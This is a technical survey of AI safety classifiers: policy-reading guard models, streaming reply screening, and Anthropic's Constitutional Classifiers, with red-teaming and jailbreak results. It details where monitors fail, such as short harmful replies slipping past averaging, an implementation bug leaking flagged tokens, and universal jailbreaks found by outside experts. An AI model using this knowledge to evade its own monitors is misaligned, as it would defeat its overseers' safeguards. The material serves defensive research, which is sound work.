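The models are an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns what the risks are in practice. Changing a policy this way is faster than retraining a classifier, but safety reasoning uses a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI.

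OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner on only some content. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out content on those subjects, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. In some cases the review runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait, but the system can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports accuracy on an internal test that gave the models several policies at once. The 120-billion-parameter version was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%, and GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger general model, reached 43.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, for example,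 a model that was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score 47%.

Both versions beat GPT-5 on the public moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, with an F1 of 82.9 against 79.8. On ToxicChat, a public collection of real questions to a chatbot, they scored 79.3 and 79.9, below GPT-5's 81.0. These F1 scores don't measure how many harmless requests the models would block at a given threshold.

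OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for complex risks. A model that reads the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, is most useful when the rules change often, when labelled examples are scarce or when a delay doesn't matter.

For the student's question, an operator could write that the policy permits medical uses and effects of toxins but not making, purifying or dispersing them. A model that applies these rules correctly would allow the question and block the follow-up about purification. The risk of a wrong refusal is greater if the policy doesn't mention medicine, because the model then has to infer the intended rule and may treat "delivers the toxin" as a description of a weapon. The model's reasoning can also contain rules that are not in the policy, a problem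 OpenAI acknowledges. The remedy is the quickest of the three, since the operator can add one line to the policy and test it the same day.

### Whether a screening model should reason before judging

Writing out a chain of thought takes time and computing power, so it is worth doing only if it improves the verdicts enough. In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether it does. Many comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models also differ in size, training data or design. A fairer test compares the same underlying model with and without reasoning.

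Na trained two versions of each of two models on the training set of GuardReasoner, a screening model that reasons before each verdict. Every example in the set has a label and a written rationale. One version learned to write the rationale and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. In *AdaGuard*, a study from the bank Capital One, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that can work in either mode. They tested it on five public benchmarks and on policies from 20 categories excluded from its training. They also ran DynaGuard, an existing model that reads policies at run time, in both modes.

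| Model and test (F1) | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, public benchmarks (Na) | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| T5-base, public benchmarks (Na) | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| AdaGuard, public benchmarks (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| AdaGuard, unfamiliar policies (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| DynaGuard, public benchmarks (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | 84.0 | 84.8 |
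| DynaGuard, unfamiliar policies (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | 79.6 | 79.4 |

On the public benchmarks, where the categories of harm are mostly familiar, reasoning made almost no difference except to T5-base. That small model has difficulty generating long text, and Na gives its result little weight. The clearest gain was a modest 1.6 points, for AdaGuard on unfamiliar policies. Reasoning also increased the average time per judgement from 2.64 seconds to 11.55.

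#### The case for a single pass

Na argues that there was no improvement because the model has effectively settled on a verdict before it writes any reasoning. When he had GuardReasoner write its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed in only 5.08% of cases. This is weak evidence, since a model that reasoned well would also reach the same verdict each time. For a more persuasive test, Na trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal activations at the end of the reasoning, then applied it near the beginning. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 at both points.

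LeanGuard, which doesn't reason, had an average F1 of 82.9, compared with 82.1 and 82.5 for two versions of GuardReasoner with about one and three billion parameters. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation. The difference in F1 is too small to matter much, and LeanGuard is built on a newer model, so the comparison shows only that a small model without reasoning can be good enough.

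The gap was much larger when Na limited false alarms to 1%. LeanGuard then caught less than half of the harmful items (44.8%), and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* had found a similar loss of recall at strict limits, so the evidence for this does not come from Na alone.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, also by Na, extends the argument to conversations with images. Its two-billion-parameter screening model, ResponseGuard, condenses the request, the reply and any image into one list of numbers. It compares this list with two reference points for safe content and four for harmful content, all learned in training, and turns the similarities into a probability of harm. Na trained it on the data used to train GuardReasoner-VL, a three-billion-parameter reasoning model, but removed the written reasoning.

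ResponseGuard did slightly better than the reasoning model on replies, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, and worse on requests, with 75.9 against 78.7. Most of the difference on requests came from two tests that involve images, and on text alone the gap was about one point. Na suspects that both models are limited by how well they perceive images, but he did not test this directly. The two models are also built on different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. ResponseGuard typically took 68 milliseconds per judgement, while the reasoning model wrote about 238 tokens and took ten seconds.

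ResponseGuard is fast enough to run again after every sentence of a reply. In one test, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na had chosen the threshold for interrupting so that replies would be stopped early, and a chatbot for the public would need a much stricter one.

#### Where reasoning may still be worth its cost

The best evidence for reasoning comes from *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), which tested whether a model uses the policy it is given. The researchers took unsafe conversations and removed from the policy only the rules those conversations broke. A model that follows the written policy should then change its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 82% with it. Reasoning also made its verdicts more consistent when the rules were shuffled, raising agreement from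 79.6% to 89.1%.

DynaGuard, which its developers trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark while relying on general ideas of harm. This is a serious weakness for an operator whose rules differ from the usual ones. An oncology service might explicitly permit questions about toxins, and the model would still block a nursing student's question. Public benchmarks rarely reveal this weakness because their labels mostly agree with common ideas of harm. Na concedes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and expects reasoning to help with policies that involve several steps or combinations of rules.

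But more reasoning can also make a screening model perform worse. The user guide says that a higher effort setting lets gpt-oss-safeguard consider more factors. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the smaller version, its average F1 was 90.5 at low effort, 90.0 at medium and 82.0 at high, while the time per judgement rose from 8 to 22 to 63 seconds. These results don't support the idea that longer reasoning is safer. However, the researchers were promoting a competing model, and the drop at high effort is large enough that someone should repeat the test.

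AdaGuard also has a mode in which it reasons only when it rates the combination of content and policy as difficult. During training, it received the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, and the largest penalty when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong. On unfamiliar policies, this mode matched the F1 score of reasoning every time and took about two-thirds as long.

Other developers keep the reasoning but don't have the model write it out. Li and colleagues trained a model to work through the user's intent and the relevant rules in ten internal steps, then state only the verdict and the numbers of any rules broken. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that likewise learns from written rationales in training but does not generate them when judging. *Efficient Safety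 Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that, in six of nine tests of requests, a model with hidden reasoning did better than the written-reasoning model that taught it. If such results hold up, screening models may get much of the benefit of reasoning without the long wait.

The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Na recommends a fast model for every reply and a reasoning model for requests whose intent is unclear, which resembles what OpenAI already does in biology. ResponseGuard's scores could help decide which cases to send to the reasoning model. When Na set aside the half of its judgements in which it was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A provider would want to send on a case like the student's question about ricin, but that depends on the fast model giving it an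 uncertain score rather than a confidently wrong one.

Written reasoning can also help the operator correct the policy, even where it doesn't change the verdict. If the model blocks the student and cites the rule on delivery mechanisms, the operator knows which line of the policy to rewrite, which a score of 0.7 alone wouldn't show. This works only if the stated reason is the real one. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that developers should test whether a model's rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it, and that most evaluations still mainly assess the final verdict.

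## Screening an answer while it is being written

People who use a chatbot expect text to appear almost at once, but a complete answer is easier to judge, because a harmless opening can lead to something dangerous. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, where several paragraphs into the answer, the model starts explaining how to make it. If the system shows each word as the answering model writes it, the user may have read those instructions before a check at the end can block them. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this, but makes everyone who asks about pesticides wait.

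### Holding back, checking by sentence and scoring every token

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SentGuard* how much delay different kinds of screening add. They replayed stored replies as if a model were writing them. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, each roughly a sentence, and their screening model took 36 milliseconds per check. At 40 tokens per second, a reply of this length takes four seconds to write. The table combines their estimates of the added delay with the waits that follow from that speed.

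| Method | Wait before the first text | Delay added by the checks | Harmful text the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything, check at the end | Almost none | 36 ms | All of it |
| Hold the whole reply, check at the end | About 4 seconds | 36 ms | None, if the check catches it |
| Pause after each sentence to check it | About 0.3 seconds | 576 ms | Sentences the checks let through |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | About 0.3 seconds | 36 ms | Sentences the checks let through |
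| Score every token as it appears | Almost none | None, if scoring keeps up with writing | Everything up to the token that triggers the stop |

SentGuard uses the fourth method. The answering model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer while the screening model checks the previous one. At 40 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 250 milliseconds to write, so the check finishes first, and only the check on the last sentence adds any delay. At 320 tokens per second, the sentence takes about 31 milliseconds, the checks fall slightly behind, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures come from simulations, and a busy commercial service could be slower, but they suggest that delay is a weak argument against checking each sentence as it is written.

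Accuracy is a bigger problem, because a screening model that judges complete replies well can do badly on partial ones. Yu and colleagues tested this on StreamSafe, their own collection of conversations, in which replies include the answering model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard, a screening model that normally reads the complete reply, had an F1 of 95.3 when used that way. When it reread the reply after every sentence, and a single flag was enough to stop the reply, it flagged 45.4% of the safe replies. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 on complete replies and flagged 59.4% of the safe ones when it checked after every sentence.

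Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on partial replies as well as complete ones. Across five benchmarks, it flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies and caught 90.5% of unsafe ones within two sentences. Its advantage over Qwen3Guard varies widely between benchmarks. On replies from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them, SentGuard flagged 4.6% of safe replies and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2%.

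### Training with one label for the whole reply

Sharma and colleagues' reply classifier scores the reply after every token. It is a language model with an added component, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state at each token into a probability of harm. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it can process each new token in one step without rereading the text. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply.

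The training data have only one label per reply. The label $y$ is 1 if the full sequence of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. But in use, the classifier has to judge a prefix, the first $T'$ tokens, without knowing the rest. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the label of the whole sequence from every prefix, using this loss (the quantity that training reduces):

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

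The sum contains one term for each prefix. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful reply and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model as it learns to classify, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

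The classifier's score for an unfinished reply is a forecast of whether the complete reply will be harmful. Suppose equal numbers of harmful and harmless training replies begin with the same sentence about how a pesticide affects the nerves. The loss is lowest if the classifier gives that sentence a score of 0.5, even though the sentence itself is harmless.

#### Why one high score ends the reply

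In use, the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If the score rises to 0.9 at the fiftieth token and would have fallen to 0.1 at the sixtieth, the user never sees the sixtieth. Sharma and colleagues brought this into training by replacing the current score with the running maximum, the highest score so far:

$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_\tau$ is the logit, the value head's raw output at token $\tau$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. A logit of zero corresponds to 50%.

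For example, a classifier might give the four tokens of a harmless reply scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If the loss uses each token's current score, the four cross-entropy terms add up to about 1.5. If it uses the running maximum, the scores become 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the terms add up to about 3.7. The mistake at the second token then counts three times, so training more strongly discourages isolated high scores in harmless text.

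The running maximum can make training unstable early on, because each term provides a learning signal only for the token with the highest score. The team therefore started with the current score and gradually shifted the weight to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training. They report that using the maximum improved performance.

The team also checked whether the classifier stopped replies soon enough. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. For the replies that the reply classifier stopped, the team cut the text at the first token above the threshold and had a language model judge what was left. The model rated 117 of these fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The software also has to act on the flag immediately. During an earlier red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to defeat the safeguards, an implementation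 error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

#### More tokens, more chances of a false alarm

The risk of a false alarm grows with each token of a reply, as it does with each check in a long task. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average reply length of about 607 tokens. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the system would cut off about 0.6% of harmless replies of that length. For that share to fall to 0.05%, the chance per token would have to fall to about one in 1.2 million.

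A long reply is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a short one because it has more tokens that could score above the threshold. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the effect is smaller than it would be if the scores were independent. A provider can compensate by raising the threshold, but the screening model would then catch fewer harmful replies. Reducing isolated high scores would let the provider lower the threshold again.

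### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the effect of isolated high scores from a probe that reads the answering model's internal activations. The answering model already computes those activations, so scoring every token takes almost no extra computation. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters.

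Their first change was to average the logits over a window of $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They used a window of 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless reply have a logit of −4, which is a probability of about 2%, and one has a logit of +6, which is 99.8%. With a threshold of 50%, that one token would end the reply if each score counted separately. The average logit is (15 × −4 + 6) / 16, or about −3.4, which corresponds to 3.3%, so the reply continues.

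Averaging also delays the response to real harm. If the text becomes harmful and every new token has a logit of +6, the average only rises above zero at the seventh harmful token. Without averaging, the system would have stopped at the first. (In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a single stored number and gives older scores less and less weight.)

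The second change affects how much each position counts in training. The probe, like Sharma and colleagues' classifier, learns from one label per exchange. An equal penalty at every position would push the score of a shared harmless opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the positions by softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

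$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ (not the token index above) controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The team set it to 1.

If a reply has just two positions, with averaged logits of −4 and +4, their weights are about 0.0003 and 0.9997. If the reply is harmful but starts harmlessly, the low first score is correct for the opening, and the weighted loss is only 0.02. With equal weights, the loss would average about 2.0 and training would push the first score up. If the whole reply is harmless, the high second score is a false alarm. It gets almost all the weight, so the loss is about 4.0, twice what it would be with equal weights. The weighting therefore lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score with almost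 no penalty, but heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm. It has much the same purpose as the running maximum, but lets more than one token contribute to learning.

The team tested probes with and without each change on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming, setting every probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Either change alone made attacks succeed less often, and the two together worked best. The probe with both changes stopped almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In Anthropic's later cascade, a probe of this kind selects exchanges for a stronger classifier to check, and the final score for those exchanges combines both results.

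Averaging can also hide very short harmful replies. Lenin and colleagues note that a rule requiring a long run of high scores, or a high average over a window, may fail to stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Few benchmarks contain many such answers, so overall benchmark results barely reflect the problem. Their own system stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70.

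### Labels that start where the harm starts

With softmax weighting, the probe has to learn which part of a harmful exchange is harmful. For HaloGuard 2.0, a reply-screening model with 0.8 billion parameters and publicly available weights, Lenin and colleagues marked where the harm begins in the training data. They call this point the onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. They label tokens before the onset safe and tokens from the onset on unsafe. Tokens within 16 places of the onset count for more in the loss, because the model learns from them when to stop a reply. With these labels, the harmless opening of the pesticide answer should get a low score whatever follows it.

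The first version could do well in training by judging the question and paying little attention to the answer, because only 3,122 of its 144,721 unsafe training replies had any safe text before the harm. To test whether it did this, the team made 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

The model flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. Lenin and colleagues argue that a model judging the replies by their content would sometimes have made that mistake. In the harmful replies, the first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. With this kind of shortcut, a sensitive question can lead to a block even when the answer is a refusal or a safety warning.

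#### Corrective training on counterfactual replies

The team then trained a copy of the model on 106,043 counterfactual replies. They paired each safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same question, similar in length and vocabulary. About half of the unsafe replies began with safe text, such as a caveat or an overview. A language model wrote the safe and harmful parts of these replies separately, so the team knew exactly where the harm began. An independent judge checked the labels of both replies in each pair.

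Two failed experiments show why the pairs matter. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the screening model began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe replies in each pair. The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on ordinary benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. The team suspects that the screening model had partly learned to recognise the writing styles of the different models.

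Even the final corrective data did not produce a good model by themselves, so the team averaged the parameters of the original and corrected models. The results across six benchmarks, with 12,347 replies in total, were:

| | Original model | Released HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |

The improvement is large, but these figures probably overstate the model's performance. The team chose the two stopping thresholds on the same benchmarks, though this made little difference, since F1 was 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other. But they had also used errors on the benchmarks to decide what the corrective training should cover. They removed copies and near-copies of the test items, but the training could still have targeted the kinds of mistake that these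 tests contain.

A 14.3% false-alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, though the benchmarks contain many more borderline replies. Averaging the models also weakened their ability to catch replies that become harmful partway through, which the corrective training was meant to provide. In an earlier round, the averaged model caught 47.6% of these replies, compared with 72.6% for the corrected model alone. The corrected model had a lower F1 on the benchmarks (76.3, against 81.0 for the averaged model), but a provider mainly worried about harm late in a reply might reasonably prefer it.

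HaloGuard's reported speed is 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when one graphics processor screens 64 replies at once. That figure is each reply's share of a step that takes 23.7 milliseconds for all 64, and the user's wait depends on the full step. An answering model that writes 40 tokens per second takes 25 milliseconds per token, so the screening model just keeps up. If the answering model wrote 80 tokens per second, the screening model would fall behind unless the provider made the step faster. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text on the most dangerous subjects, because screening can stop a reply only after the first harmful tokens have been written.

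### Predicting where a reply is heading

A screening model that waits for the onset of harmful text can flag a reply only after some of that text has been written. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, describe StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. Its estimate can be high for the unfinished sentence "To build a bomb, first you must", before any instruction has appeared.

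To create the training targets, the team took partial replies to unsafe requests and had four language models continue each one four times. A version of Qwen3Guard, another screening model, scored the completed replies from 0 to 1, and the average became the target for that partial reply. If 12 of the 16 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. Sharma and colleagues' classifier also learns to forecast, but from only one ending per training reply. Averaging over 16 endings gives a less noisy target but requires generating and scoring all of them. The method also doesn't need onset labels.

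The largest version of StreamGuard, with eight billion parameters, had an average F1 of 81.9 on the same six benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used. The comparable streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 80.4. Two Qwen3Guard models that saw the full reply both scored 83.6. StreamGuard, which judges partial text, was therefore 1.7 points below the best models that wait for the full reply. HaloGuard also scored 83.6, but its team had used errors on these benchmarks to design its training.

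Kavumba and colleagues also measured when StreamGuard intervened in 813 unsafe replies. It intervened on time, meaning by the end of the first harmful sentence, in 92.6% of them, intervened later in 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. The streaming Qwen3Guard intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Even with an on-time intervention, the user may see most of a harmful sentence. In 91% of the replies, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, so the test provides little evidence about answers like the one on pesticides, which become dangerous several paragraphs in.

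Forecasting introduces another kind of false alarm, in which the system stops a reply that would have turned out to be safe. If the forecasts are accurate, four in ten of the replies stopped at a score of exactly 0.6 would have ended harmlessly, for example because the answering model was about to decline. On safe replies from XSTest, StreamGuard's false-alarm rate was 4.5% and the streaming Qwen3Guard's was 4.6%, so forecasting did not noticeably increase false alarms there.

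How the team combined the 16 scores made a larger difference. When they used the score of the most harmful continuation as the target instead of the average, the share of unsafe replies that StreamGuard flagged on time rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on XSTest rose to 6.8% and F1 on the six benchmarks fell to 79.0. When they used the score of the least harmful continuation, false alarms fell slightly to 4.1%, but StreamGuard flagged only 82.5% of the unsafe replies on time.

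## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their refusal rates

Anthropic published its two studies of Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and 2026. For both, it paid outsiders to attack the screening system and measured how many ordinary requests the system refused. The two results need to be read together, because a system that refused everything would withstand any attack. The first version refused nearly half of all traffic.

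### The 2025 prototype

Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, a platform on which companies pay people to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The team explained the system's architecture to them and, for most of the trial, let them revise a report once after telling them which answers had passed.

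The team focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a simple calculation in which someone completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker would get a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The attacker's average chance of completing a step is then 77%, and the chance of completing ten in a row is about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate of the risk, because real steps are not independent and people can try again after a failure.

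The participants submitted 113 reports. A language model graded the answers against lists of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. No report reached half of the unguarded model's detail on all ten questions, although nine reports did so on more than six questions. No report matched the unguarded model's level of detail on more than five questions, and no participant did so on more than six across all their reports.

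Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent a mean of 4,720 hours on red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated with self-reported hours, which may have made it too high. Results also varied greatly by question, with only four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest. The team believes that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

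The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The team had prioritized resistance to attacks when designing the classifiers and setting the thresholds. The trial therefore showed that classifiers could withstand a long attack, but not that they could do so with a refusal rate low enough for a usable product.

### The improved version of 2025

Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They trained these classifiers on two constitutions, and the two sets of results are easy to confuse.

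The first constitution covered CBRN weapons, as in the trial. To compare systems, the team replayed a tenth of the trial's prompts. About 14% succeeded against a model that relied only on its training to refuse harmful requests. Adding the prototype's request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding its reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The improved classifiers let through even fewer, and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. But participants had devised these attacks against the prototype, and nobody had yet spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in the improved classifiers.

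The study's best-known figures come from its second constitution, which covered only chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. Software had generated these attempts from ten questions, so they did not adapt to the system's answers as a human attacker's would. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The team also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a screening model, with instructions but no special training. All three versions of this screener required more computation and refused more ordinary conversations than the trained classifiers.

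The request classifier accounted for about 97% of the extra computation. It was the same size as the reply classifier but had much more text to process. Requests averaged 19,323 tokens, including any earlier conversation and attachments, while replies averaged about 607.

The refusal rate rose by an average of 0.38 points, but the classifiers affect people who work in chemistry much more. As noted earlier, the false-alarm rate was 1.50% on the MMLU chemistry questions and 26.05% on those from GPQA. In real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the answering model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total.

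### Judging the request and the reply together

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps and paid attackers to test each version. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. Some versions were tested more than others, so the team divided each version's count by the number of attack queries it received.

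| System | Cost of screening (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

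The first change replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier. Further testing of the 2025 design had found harmful exchanges in which neither the request nor the reply looked harmful enough by itself.

A classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced the smaller model that had screened replies, and it read the requests too. These changes raised the computing cost of screening by 50%, but the rate of vulnerabilities and the share of refused queries both fell by about half. Changing the threshold would have lowered one rate and raised the other, so the extra context seems to have made the classifier better at distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

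Attackers also needed longer to break the exchange classifier. They found four universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight questions, against the separate classifiers, and finding one took 27 hours on average. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

These numbers are small, however. If the 15 vulnerabilities had been distributed at random across all the attack queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different answering models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

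### Escalating a case instead of refusing it

The next step was to reduce the computation needed by using a cascade of a small classifier and a larger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on recognising objects in images, where a quick first check discarded most of the material and slower checks handled the unclear cases.

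Suppose a doctor asks how atropine counteracts nerve-agent poisoning. A small classifier may flag the question because it mentions nerve agents. If that flag were enough to refuse the request, the doctor would get no answer. In a cascade, the flag only sends the question to the larger classifier, which can classify it as a question about treatment and allow the answer. The mistaken flag then adds only some computation and perhaps a short delay.

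The first classifier can therefore use a threshold that would be too low for a single-stage system. It can also be a weaker model, because it does not have to distinguish a doctor's question from a poisoner's as long as it flags both. Its misses are more serious, because the larger classifier never checks an exchange that the first one lets through, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

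About 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. The first was about a third of the size but read ten times as many exchanges, so it used roughly 77% of the compute. Overall, screening used 5.4 times less compute than with the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving came from the cascade, because the newer, more efficient second classifier would have reduced compute threefold by itself.

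The rates of vulnerabilities and refusals hardly changed. Attackers may have had an easier task this time, because the team had given them sample questions with the grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000. The team had also replaced four of the eight questions. No single attack in the paid programme got the model to answer all of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which took substantial effort and automated tools. A low count from a bounty programme therefore doesn't guarantee that a more determined attacker will fail.

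### A probe as the first stage

The first classifier used most of the compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run on every exchange.

From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic tested the new system in a shadow deployment, in which it classified live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without intervening. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated queries would have gone ahead.

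Screening now used about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The 3.5% in the table is relative to the computation the 2025 design used for screening, not to the answering model's computation. If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the answering model's computation, the new system would add less than 1%.

#### Why combining two scores works better

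For escalated exchanges, the system does not simply adopt the larger classifier's verdict. It combines the logits from the probe and the classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange whose combined score is above a logit of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. If the probe scores the doctor's question at +2 and the classifier scores it at −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer goes through. If the probe scores a harmful exchange at +3 and the classifier scores it at −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, and the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

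Averaging the two models' scores helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose two equally good models give harmless and harmful exchanges scores that follow bell curves, with the averages four standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, either model alone catches about 82% of harmful exchanges. The average of their scores catches 99.5% if their errors are independent, 94% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 84% if the correlation is 0.9.

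Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two text classifiers, one small and one larger, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The small classifier's rankings of the exchanges were closer to the larger classifier's than the probe's were. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, whereas combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest improvement. A likely reason is that both classifiers learned from the text, while the probe uses the answering model's internal processing of it.

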